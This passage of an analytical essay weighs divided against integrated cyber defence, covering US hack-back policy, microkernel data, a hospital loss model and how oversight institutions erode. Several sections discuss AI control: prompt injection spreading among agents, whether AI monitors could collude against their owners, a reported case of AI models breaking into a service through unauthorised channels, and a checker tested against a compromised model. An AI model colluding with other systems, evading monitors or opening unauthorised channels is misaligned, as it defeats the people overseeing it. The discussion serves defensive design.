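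Several members of Congress have tried to change this. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a 2019 bill that never passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's system to disrupt an attack or monitor the attacker. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data. Lawfare pointed out that the bill covered any company that suffered an attack, so the hackers these companies acted against could have ranged from ordinary criminals to the best state hackers.

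The main argument for hack-back is that there are too few police. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Some large companies own much of the infrastructure criminals use and have intelligence as good as a government's. By the time an official has approved an operation, the attacker may have moved.

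The usual objection to counterattacks is misattribution, or blaming the wrong party. Attackers work through other people's machines, so a counterattack may hit an innocent owner, such as a dental practice. Even if companies identified the right target 98 per cent of the time, and each case were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 operations would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A counterattack on the right target can also spread to other machines. The Contrarian's *Trump Just Gave Corporations a License to Hack* cites Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant, which later turned up on tens of thousands of computers worldwide.

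A counterattack may also provoke retaliation. CSIS reports that companies fear reprisals against their staff, particularly from drug cartels. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources 16 days after the American government endorsed private hacking in August 2026. The timing is weak evidence of escalation, since revising a national law normally takes far longer than 16 days.

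The shortage of police doesn't by itself mean that companies need permission to attack, because they can already find targets, prepare evidence and take it to a judge, as they do in takedowns. The case for allowing attacks is strongest when a criminal's server is in a country that ignores American court orders, because neither a lawsuit nor a seizure can reach it.

### The presidential memorandum of August 2026

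President Trump approved a programme for cyberattacks by private companies five months after an adviser in the White House's cyber office ruled them out. The adviser, Thomas Lind, told a conference in March 2026 that "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," according to Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*.

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies, under contract to the government, spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them. A director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to an armed attack. Tom's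 Hardware notes that the memorandum doesn't forbid such operations outright and leaves authority over them to a classified annex. A company that hits an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it.

The programme is much narrower than a general right to hack back, because companies act for the government and only with its approval. WUWM's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) also stresses that the memorandum leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged. The memorandum's wording follows the exemption for law enforcement in the 1986 act, though a court might have to decide whether a contractor's attack qualifies.

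Even so, the memorandum divides power less than a court-authorised takedown does. It involves a judge only when the law requires one, and American law generally does not require a warrant to search a foreigner's property abroad. Both directors belong to the executive branch and answer to officials whom the president can dismiss. Requiring both to agree may catch an error by one, but it protects poorly against an improper order from above.

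Companies may also sign commercial agreements with other firms, receive threat information from them and propose attacks based on it. One company could therefore find a target, have a financial reason to recommend it and then attack it. Firms that now share evidence for defence may hesitate to do so if it could be used to destroy something. Neil Shah, an industry analyst quoted in Fair Observer, expects security chiefs to want assurances about this.

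The limits on targets are loose as well. The memorandum's text excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and it presumes that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A Russian gang that sometimes works for Russian intelligence could therefore be a lawful target, although CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding attacks on groups associated with a state. Moscow could see an attack on such a gang as an attack on the state.

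The memorandum also directs the centre that runs the programme to use automation where appropriate. The Contrarian asks whether the safeguards will still be rigorous after the 50th operation. If software prepares the requests and two busy directors sign them, their approval could become a formality, like that of the hospital analyst who accepts every recommendation within seconds.

Companies may not be eager to join. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* warns that the programme gives them no protection from civil lawsuits over collateral damage. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of large companies will accept such poorly defined legal risks. In mid-October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled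 how to pay or protect participants.

Private disruption units outside the programme are still bound by the older limits. CSIS cites Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and a newer unit at Google as examples. These units can sue, close accounts on their own services and give evidence to police, but they can't break into a criminal's server on their own authority. The FBI, meanwhile, is expanding disruption through the courts. Its September 2026 strategy includes court-authorised tools for remote disruption, and AI agents subject to human review, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

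### Letters of marque

Some politicians want to go further and revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. The US constitution lets Congress grant them. On 15 July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let the president license private hackers. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Lee's office, names cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries as targets, so the bill reaches beyond the criminal groups in the August memorandum. According to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, licence holders would post a bond and could use malware and seize digital assets abroad. Some of the money would go back to American victims, and some would pay for future bounties.

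Aspen Digital, a policy group, considers the idea a relic unsuited to the speed and secrecy of modern attacks. But the old system had a safeguard that would still be useful. A privateer who captured a ship had to bring it before a prize court, where the owner could argue that the capture was unlawful and get the ship back. A court could similarly review a seizure of cryptocurrency, holding the money until the owner had a chance to claim it. CSIS suggests starting the August programme with seizures of this kind. Court review would help the dental practice much less if a privateer had already wiped its computer.

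## Can divided services defend as well as one integrated system?

The planners of a botnet takedown can divide the work among a researcher, a judge and the police because they usually have weeks. A hospital under attack may have only minutes, and each message between separate defensive services could use up some of that time. Dividing the hospital's defence is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

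### Least privilege and separate keys

Two principles that computer scientists set out in the 1970s underlie most divided designs. One is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions their task requires. If the hospital's attachment scanner has no access to the pharmacy database, an intruder who takes over the scanner does not gain access either. The principle also simplifies investigations, because auditors who suspect misuse of a permission need to examine only the few programs that hold it.

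Threshold approval is based on separation of privilege, which means that an action requires two or more keys held by different parties, as a safe-deposit box may need both the bank's key and the customer's. A related rule is to minimise the mechanisms that all users share, because a fault in one can harm everyone.

### What compartments would have done for Linux

Some of the few figures on how much such principles help come from operating systems. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, including the file system, network software and the drivers that control devices. All of this code has full control of the machine, so a flaw in the driver for a wireless accessory can give an attacker that same control. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel, such as dividing memory among programs and passing messages between them. The file system, network software and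 each driver run outside the kernel as separate programs with limited permissions.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated as critical in late 2017. For each flaw, they judged whether an attacker could still have harmed a faultless application that needed the network, file storage and the display if the same functions had run on a microkernel. Two of the researchers classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify.

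| Result with a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot harm the application | 33 | 29% |
| The same, but only if a mathematical proof shows that the kernel is correct | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop one service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

The study's main finding is that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical, because the attacker would not control the whole machine. This overstates the benefit, since 38 per cent would still let an attacker steal or alter data. The results also assume that applications protect themselves from the services they use, for example by encrypting files before storing them, which most existing applications don't do. The researchers classified the flaws by judgement, on paper, and Heiser is one of the creators of seL4, the microkernel the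 study used as its model. The most dependable figure is the 29 per cent, which requires neither a proof nor unusually careful applications. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

One of the five unimproved flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection, which an attacker could use to replace the software that starts the phone before the kernel loads. So a narrow permission can still lead to complete control. In the hospital, a service that only installs updates would need close attention for the same reason.

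### What compartments cost

When an application requests a file, the processor has to switch between programs more often on a microkernel than on Linux. In *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) estimated how much processor time this switching takes on a computer that makes 61,000 such requests a second. If each request needs two round trips between programs, and each round trip takes about 1,000 processor cycles, the total is 2 × 61,000 × 1,000 = 122 million cycles a second, or about 4 per cent of a three-gigahertz processor core. This is a rough calculation for a talk, but it suggests that the performance problems of 1980s microkernels are no longer a good reason to reject the design.

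The need for expertise is a greater obstacle. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that proving the kernel's 8,500 lines of code correct took 11 person-years. The kernel has no file system, network software or drivers of its own, and most organisations that used it successfully either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of Heiser's university. Newer toolkits are making it easier to use. Several commercial microkernels, which lack such proofs, have had critical flaws despite their compartments.

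Ordinary networks rarely have such clean divisions. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, points out that a better AI model does not give an attacker a route between parts of a network that aren't connected. But it also finds that almost no organisation has one consistent barrier. Most have years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished installations, with gaps that attackers can use. A hospital with 50 services would have to maintain the limits on all of them.

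The 4 per cent figure is also a poor estimate of the delay caused by dividing authority between people, because two programs can exchange a message in less than a microsecond, while an administrator may take 20 minutes to answer a request from another department.

### A model of delay and failure

A simple model can compare the cost of delay with the benefit of smaller failures:

yearly loss = (attacks × loss per minute × delay) + (fault rate × damage)

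Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large group of hospitals faces 12 serious attacks a year, and each costs $50,000 for every minute before the defence responds. An integrated system responds in one minute, while a design divided into 50 services of equal size takes 20 minutes. The integrated system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault each year, as does each of the 50 services. A serious fault in the integrated system does $2 billion of damage.

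| Design | Loss from delay | Expected loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | $0.6 million | $20 million | $20.6 million |
| Divided, harm proportional to size | $12 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Divided, harm grows with the square of size | $12 million | $0.4 million | $12.4 million |

If harm is proportional to size, a fault in one of the 50 services does $40 million of damage. The expected loss from faults is still 50 × 0.01 × $40 million = $20 million, so dividing the system only adds $11.4 million in delay costs. If harm grows with the square of size, a fault in a service with a fiftieth of the reach does 1/2,500 of the damage, or $0.8 million, and the expected loss from faults falls to $0.4 million.

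Division is therefore better only if large failures are disproportionately harmful or if it makes faults rarer. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. With these numbers, the two designs are equally good when doubling the size of a failure multiplies the harm by about 2.3. The harm could easily grow by more than that if a failure covered a whole region, because hospitals could not take one another's patients.

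If harm is only proportional, the fault rate of each service would have to fall from 1 per cent to below 0.43 per cent. Smaller programs may achieve this. Heiser compares a second-year student's 569-line network driver for an seL4-based system with a 4,775-line Linux driver for the same device. However, the hospitals could make mistakes configuring 50 services. They would also have to get used to frequent small failures, since the chance of at least one fault in a year would rise from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

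The model also assumes that the other 49 services keep working when one fails. If the services depend on one another, dividing the defence can be worse than leaving it whole. Suppose five of the 50 services, including the one that checks logins, are so essential that a fault in any of them stops everything. Those five alone would produce an expected loss of 5 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $100 million, five times the expected loss from faults in the integrated system.

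The calculation also omits missed attacks. An attack that nobody notices for a day would cost 1,440 minutes × $50,000 = $72 million. Even if harm grew with the square of size, one extra miss like this every eight years would cancel the benefit of division. The hospitals can reduce that risk by sharing information while keeping the power to act separate.

Pre-authorising some actions could reduce the delay in the model. If services handled nine of the 12 attacks this way in one minute each, and only three needed the 20-minute procedure, the loss from delay would fall from $12 million to $3.45 million.

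### A coordinator with full authority

A person or system must combine the services' findings and decide which service should respond. If all 50 services obey this coordinator, whoever captures it controls the whole defence. A 1 per cent yearly chance of capture would add $20 million to the expected loss, making the divided design more expensive than the integrated one even if harm grew with the square of size. In that case, a chance of about 0.4 per cent would cancel the divided design's advantage.

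A shared login system, or an update channel like the one the SolarWinds attackers used, can have a coordinator's power over every service without looking like a coordinator. seL4 begins with a program that holds the rights to all free memory. That program can give portions to other programs to manage independently, but it can also take them back.

One solution is to fix the limits before the system starts. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, designers decide in advance which components exist and which may communicate. A hospital could likewise let the coordinator request the isolation of a ward computer but give it no way to raise the hourly cap or add pumps to the list of permitted targets. A captured coordinator could still do harm within the cap, but it could not exceed it. The drawback is that the hospital could not quickly give a service a new task during an unfamiliar attack.

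### Attacks on the links between services

Fifty services can have up to 1,225 links, one for every pair. A compromised service might send false requests over any of its links. A digital signature would prove which service sent a request, but not that the hospital still controlled that service.

If the services use language models, prompt injection can also spread along the links. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) cites security testing in which an attack on one AI agent spread to 48 per cent of the agents running alongside it. Fokou's design prevents agents with the same parent from communicating directly. Besides restricting messages to a fixed format, the hospital could remove the links it didn't need. If each service had links to only two others, 50 links would be enough.

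An attacker can also block the link between the service that detects intruders and the one that isolates machines, so that no machine is isolated. Biggs and colleagues found a similar limit in Linux, where encryption can stop a compromised file system from revealing an application's data but cannot make it deliver the files. Each hospital service needs a safe default for when messages stop arriving, such as continuing to enforce its last approved rules.

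### Shared software and shared mistakes

Fifty services that run the same software can all fail through the same flaw. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists called this a monoculture, comparing it to a field of one crop that a single disease can destroy. They were writing about Microsoft's dominance. CrowdStrike's faulty file later stopped millions of similar machines. Adding more services does little to reduce a risk that comes from a common cause, as in the earlier calculation for threshold approval.

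Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might expect, because different programmers find the same things difficult. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

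AI models seem to have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were general tests rather than attacks on networks, so they do not show how often two defensive models would miss the same intruder.

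Overlapping errors could let many more attacks through. Suppose each of two models misses 5 per cent of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. If the second model misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 2.5 per cent get past both, ten times as many. A hospital should therefore test the models together on the same simulated attacks and count the joint failures, instead of assuming that models from different suppliers fail independently. It might get more independence by replacing one of the models with fixed rules, such as a ban on copying the whole pharmacy database.

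Variety can also help defenders notice more. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that groups of AI agents with different ways of thinking are more likely to make deep discoveries than one superintelligent agent. They are writing about scientific research, where a group can explore many wrong ideas before finding a good one. Their argument applies well to searching for unknown weaknesses, but much less well when a hospital has ten minutes to decide whether to disconnect its pharmacy.

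### Could AI services collude?

Separate AI services can check one another only if they do not cooperate against their owners. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent such collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He writes that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, when they interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, and when it succeeds even if some refuse to take part.

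Designers can reverse these conditions by using many systems with different training, assigning some to find fault with others, and making sure that any one critic can expose a deception. They can also have each system answer a single question without remembering the previous ones. Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that designers should let information pass only through a few planned channels. It also assigns proposing, carrying out and overseeing plans to separate systems, while people choose which plan to follow.

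The benefit of several critics depends on how different they are. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a deception, five critics have a 67 per cent chance between them and 20 have about 99 per cent. If all 20 are copies of one model that reason identically, the chance remains 20 per cent.

Critics of Drexler's argument reply that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all gain by it. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason. Drexler answers that this conclusion depends on unstated assumptions. He adds that a system clever enough to predict the others would also realise that some of them differed from it and had the task of catching it.

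Neither side has proved its case. Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions and keep no memory, and his position is stronger for those than for a hospital's defence. A service that kept no record of the previous day's logins could not follow an intruder who moved slowly. An instruction is also not enough to limit communication, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had used unauthorised channels. A hospital could still avoid the worst arrangement, in which two copies of one model monitor each other for months over an open connection.

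### When more safeguards add risk

Adding independent checks can make a system more dangerous, as the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. An additional part can interfere with the others. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant. People may also work less carefully when they think someone else is checking, or take greater risks because they feel protected.

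More guards also mean more potential traitors. If each guard independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a thief's accomplice, and the thief needs only one, the chance that he has help rises from 1 per cent with one guard to about 4.9 per cent with five. The same applies to a hospital that lets five services read every patient's record so that they can check one another, because any of the five could leak the records.

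Sagan's warning applies to parts that duplicate or check one another, not to a service that does a separate job with its own small set of data. For parts that do check others, the hospital should ask what new access each additional checker needs and who might work less carefully because of it. A second service that can only veto a dangerous action adds little risk of wrongful isolation, but it gives an intruder another way to block the defence.

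### Central records with separate powers to act

A hospital can centralize much of the access needed for monitoring while dividing the authority to act. CISA's advice, for example, combines central logs with narrow account permissions, a segmented network and designated people for containment.

Sharing logs across services while keeping the power to act divided would address the missed attacks that the loss model leaves out. An analyst with all the logs could notice that the same account had reset its password and then made a large download. She would have to ask another service to suspend the account, and that service could refuse a request outside its limits. An intruder who captured the log platform could learn a great deal about the hospital but could not disconnect its machines.

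Dividing the power to act among services would not stop a dishonest manager from misusing the logs, so searching them would still require several approvals. The services that send logs should be able to add entries but not delete them.

### Separating planning from execution

Fokou proposes a different division for AI agents that use software tools. The model that reasons about a task cannot act directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, which checks the action before executing it. Fixed rules settle most cases, and classifiers or a second language model examine the doubtful ones. The program also labels sensitive data so that it can, for example, stop the agent from sending a password outside the network several steps after reading it. Before a destructive action, the program saves the current state so that it can undo the change.

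To test this, he assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, so he sent 280 harmful actions directly to the checking program. The program blocked all but three (98.9 per cent) and did not block any legitimate actions in the test. A stricter setting blocked all 280. He is an independent researcher who tested his own system on his own test cases, so the results show that the design can work but are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

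The whole arrangement depends on the program that checks and executes actions. Fokou assumes that no attacker can alter this program or the channel that delivers it, though SolarWinds' attackers did that to a product customers trusted. The program also cannot judge every request from the action alone. A request to isolate the pharmacy database looks the same whether the model has found an intruder or been deceived by an attacker. The design would protect a hospital well against commands that are always wrong, such as erasing the backups, but decisions that depend on the evidence would still need another source of information or a person.

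### Roth's proposal to defend less

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, favours "defensive minimalism", which means reducing the amount that needs defending. Skilled human attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but AI agents are cheap enough to search any organisation's old websites, forgotten interfaces and past versions of code. Roth therefore wants organisations to justify keeping every open connection, feature, long-lived password and link to a supplier, and expects them to withdraw some services altogether.

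He also doubts that better detection can close the gap, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. In the loss model, taking an hour to respond to each of the 12 attacks would cost a divided defence $36 million a year. The integrated system would then be cheaper even if harm grew with the square of size. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists approval chains that need human consent among defenders' hardest problems. In draft advice based partly on a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, it calls on business leaders to decide which of these decisions to delegate to AI agents.

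Roth's approach partly avoids that choice. If removing unnecessary connections cut serious attacks from 12 to six, the additional cost of a 20-minute delay would fall from $11.4 million to $5.7 million, without giving any defender more authority. Staff could choose which connections to remove during ordinary working hours, with time to consult the wards.

A hospital cannot remove every connection. Doctors need remote access to scans, patients need to book appointments, and an old but working scanner may depend on an insecure connection to its maker. Roth himself stresses that shrinking the target does not replace fast repairs, strong logins and offline backups. The hospital still has to decide who may cut off the remaining connections in an emergency.

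## What keeps a divided defence from being merged again?

Suppose the hospital has divided its defence into 50 services. A new director arrives after a bad intrusion, decides the services are too slow, and tells the IT department to give one account the permissions of all 50. If the department can do this in an afternoon, the division doesn't protect the hospital from a director who wants to remove it. How long a division lasts depends on how many people must agree to end it, how long that takes and whether outsiders would notice. Emergencies, the cost of running separate services and the wishes of political leaders all create pressure to merge.

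### Emergencies that outlast their cause

In an emergency, people who would normally object to a merger may accept it because they expect it to be temporary. Ending the merger is harder than agreeing to it. For example, the thieves who robbed the Ronin bridge used a signing permission that the bridge's developer had obtained for a busy period and never given up.

American emergency law has a similar weakness. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency alone, which unlocks powers in many other laws. Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress meant to be able to end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, such a vote has needed the president's signature, so Congress now needs two thirds of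 each house to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

One person can therefore start and prolong an emergency, while hundreds must agree to stop it. A hospital should do the reverse, so that any duty manager could end an emergency merger of the services, but renewing it would need approval from people who had not asked for it.

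### Why buyers consolidate their security vendors

Cost and convenience also push organisations to merge their defences, though more slowly. In 2022 the research firm Gartner found that 75 per cent of the organisations it surveyed were trying to buy security products from fewer vendors, up from 29 per cent in 2020. A 2025 study by IBM and Palo Alto Networks found that the average organisation used 83 security tools from 29 vendors. Palo Alto sells a combined platform, so it benefits from making this look bad, but staff do have to learn and update each tool and work out whether several alarms come from the same event. With a single vendor, a hospital has one screen to watch and one company to hold responsible. More of Gartner's respondents expected lower risk (65 per cent) than expected to spend less on licences (29 per cent).

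Vendors are also buying each other. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, whose products control administrators' accounts. A hospital that had deliberately bought network protection from one company and protection for administrator logins from the other would lose that separation through a sale it had no say in.

The hospital can keep most of the savings and still protect the most important divisions. It could buy its email, login and machine protection from one vendor but keep its audit log and backups with another, under accounts that the first vendor's software cannot reach. Its contracts could let it cancel if the two vendors merged.

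Governments centralise for convenience too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provided for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, which prevents duplicated work. But heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objected that nobody has to disclose the flaws publicly, so the NSA and other agencies could decide whether and when to repair them. Companies are at least free to repair their own products, because participation is voluntary.

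### The 2025 order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 Trump removed many of the federal government's internal separations by instruction. In the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), he directed agency heads to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and to let agencies combine them, in order to find waste, fraud and abuse. They had 30 days to change or withdraw guidance that hindered this. Trump also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in other organisations' databases.

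Fraud is a serious reason for agencies to share data. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An agency cannot easily refuse a claim in a dead person's name if another agency holds the death records. POGO, a group that monitors the government, argued that the order goes against good data security practice and helps the administration deport people at the expense of privacy.

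Trump could override earlier presidents' orders and rules under his direct control, but he told agencies to act consistently with the law, so statutes on tax and health records still applied. Opponents sued to enforce those statutes, with mixed results. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of Trump's cost-cutting team read Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August a judge in California stopped immigration officers from using Medicaid records from the states that had sued, but in December he let them use basic details such as addresses. In November a judge in Washington found that the tax agency had probably broken the law when it gave immigration officers about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses.

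The tax agency had handed over those addresses in August, three months before the ruling. A court can stop further transfers and order officials to delete the data they received, but it cannot be sure that nobody has already used it. The transfers to immigration officers also served a different purpose from the fraud detection in the March order, though officials defended the transfers under other laws.

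### How the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum

The Board that found little value in the NSA's telephone programme has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not resign and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already due to leave, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the Board could then neither open nor close projects, though its staff could continue existing ones.

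In May a district judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the Board to reinstate both men. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges reasoned that the Board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members. They declined to infer a limit because the Board gives advice and does not decide cases. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal left the Board without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had allowed the removal of other officials despite similar objections.

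The appeal then waited for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss that agency's commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning concerns agencies with executive power, such as the power to issue binding regulations or sue companies. The Board has neither power, so *Slaughter* does not settle its case. Its former members must still show that Congress protected them from dismissal at all.

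Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, that the Democrats' lawyer had made this argument to the appeals court. He pointed out that Congress had moved the Board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. The court had not yet ruled, but the delay had already settled part of the dispute, because Felten's term had expired and he could have stayed only until January 2026.

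The Board still publishes reports under a policy it adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum. Williams explained in a speech that the policy lets staff release their work as long as one member remains. In an April 2026 report, the staff praised Section 702 and warned that too few searches for Americans might cause the government to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quoted a civil liberties lawyer who called it "a BethCLOB report". The staff have also criticised the government, finding that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. But a staff report issued under a single Republican member cannot show that members of both parties examined the secret files and agreed.

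A president can also disable the Board more quietly by leaving seats empty. By March 2017 it already lacked a quorum, and new nominations seemed unlikely to restore it soon, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). In both cases the surveillance continued while the Board was disabled. A hospital could set the opposite default. If its outside auditor's post stayed empty for 60 days, management would lose permission to search staff messages until someone filled the post.

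### What can the Super Intelligence Force do?

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), told it to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* added that it has 120 days to report on the risks and the government's role. It will also review how people report AI-related breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not specified its powers. Nothing published gives it the power to read private data, give orders to companies or interfere with a network.

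The Force's four leaders have considerable powers in their own jobs. Jay Clayton directs the intelligence agencies, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss Ferguson as freely as the others. Agencies often need this kind of coordination, but it also creates a way for one person to direct all four leaders.

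The Justice Department has set up a related task force as its main contact with the Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the task force, when asked, as they open AI-related investigations and before they bring charges. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that they can skip notification in urgent cases. Notification gives senior officials a chance to intervene early in a case against a company they favour or dislike, though it does not amount to a veto.

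### How safeguards fail

| Safeguard | Who can undo it | Evidence that remains | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rule or software setting | One person | Perhaps a change log | The next manager reverses it |
| Expiry date | Whoever may renew the power | A vote or published notice | Renewal becomes routine |
| Separate legal owner | The owner, a buyer or a legislature | Contracts and sale records | A sale, or pressure through funding |
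| Court order | A higher court | A ruling, unless sealed | It comes too late |
| Independent auditor | Whoever appoints or pays the auditor | Empty posts and missing reports | Dismissal or lack of staff |
| Public tamper-evident log | Log operators and checkers acting together | Records that don't match | Nobody reads it |
| Data never collected | Whoever controls the software, for future data only | New software or equipment | Collection starts later |

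An expiry date works best when someone other than the person who wants the power decides whether to renew it. Congress let Section 215's telephone programme lapse in 2020, after several extensions. Section 702 has lapsed too, but collection continues under an existing court order, so an expiry may take months to have an effect.

Separate ownership gives each owner the right to refuse and to sue, as the states did over Medicaid. It may also help an institution defend its independence in court. When the Supreme Court let Trump remove officials at other agencies in 2025, it described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. A year later it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protections against removal. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only that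 agency should be exempt, and new agencies cannot easily acquire a comparable history.

Courts can also find a problem without the public learning about it. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 collection but reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals. Officials had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. They had published neither by late October, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reported that the ruling was still secret in late November, while Congress was considering whether to renew the law. The deadline made the delay visible and gave the privacy group EPIC grounds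 for a lawsuit, but it would have worked better if missing it had suspended the searches.

The same International Business Times article reported that the Justice Department's inspector general had found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and being absorbed by another division. An auditing office absorbed this way can lose much of its independence even if no one is dismissed.

### Public logs that reveal tampering

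When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Many organisations can sign certificates, and traditionally any of them could certify any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these organisations, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to impersonate Google and spy on users in Iran.

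Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in response to such failures, requires issuers to record certificates in public logs. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018, so an intruder who wants Chrome to accept a false certificate has to leave a public record. The site's real owner can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

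To make later changes detectable, the operator calculates a hash of every entry, then of each pair of hashes, and so on until one remains, called the root. For four entries a, b, c and d, with hash function H,

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

Changing entry a changes H(a), and therefore the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator only needs to supply H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)), which anyone can combine with c to recalculate the root. Such a proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries and about 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could show different versions of the log to different people, but the operator signs every root, so two people who compared conflicting roots could prove the deception.

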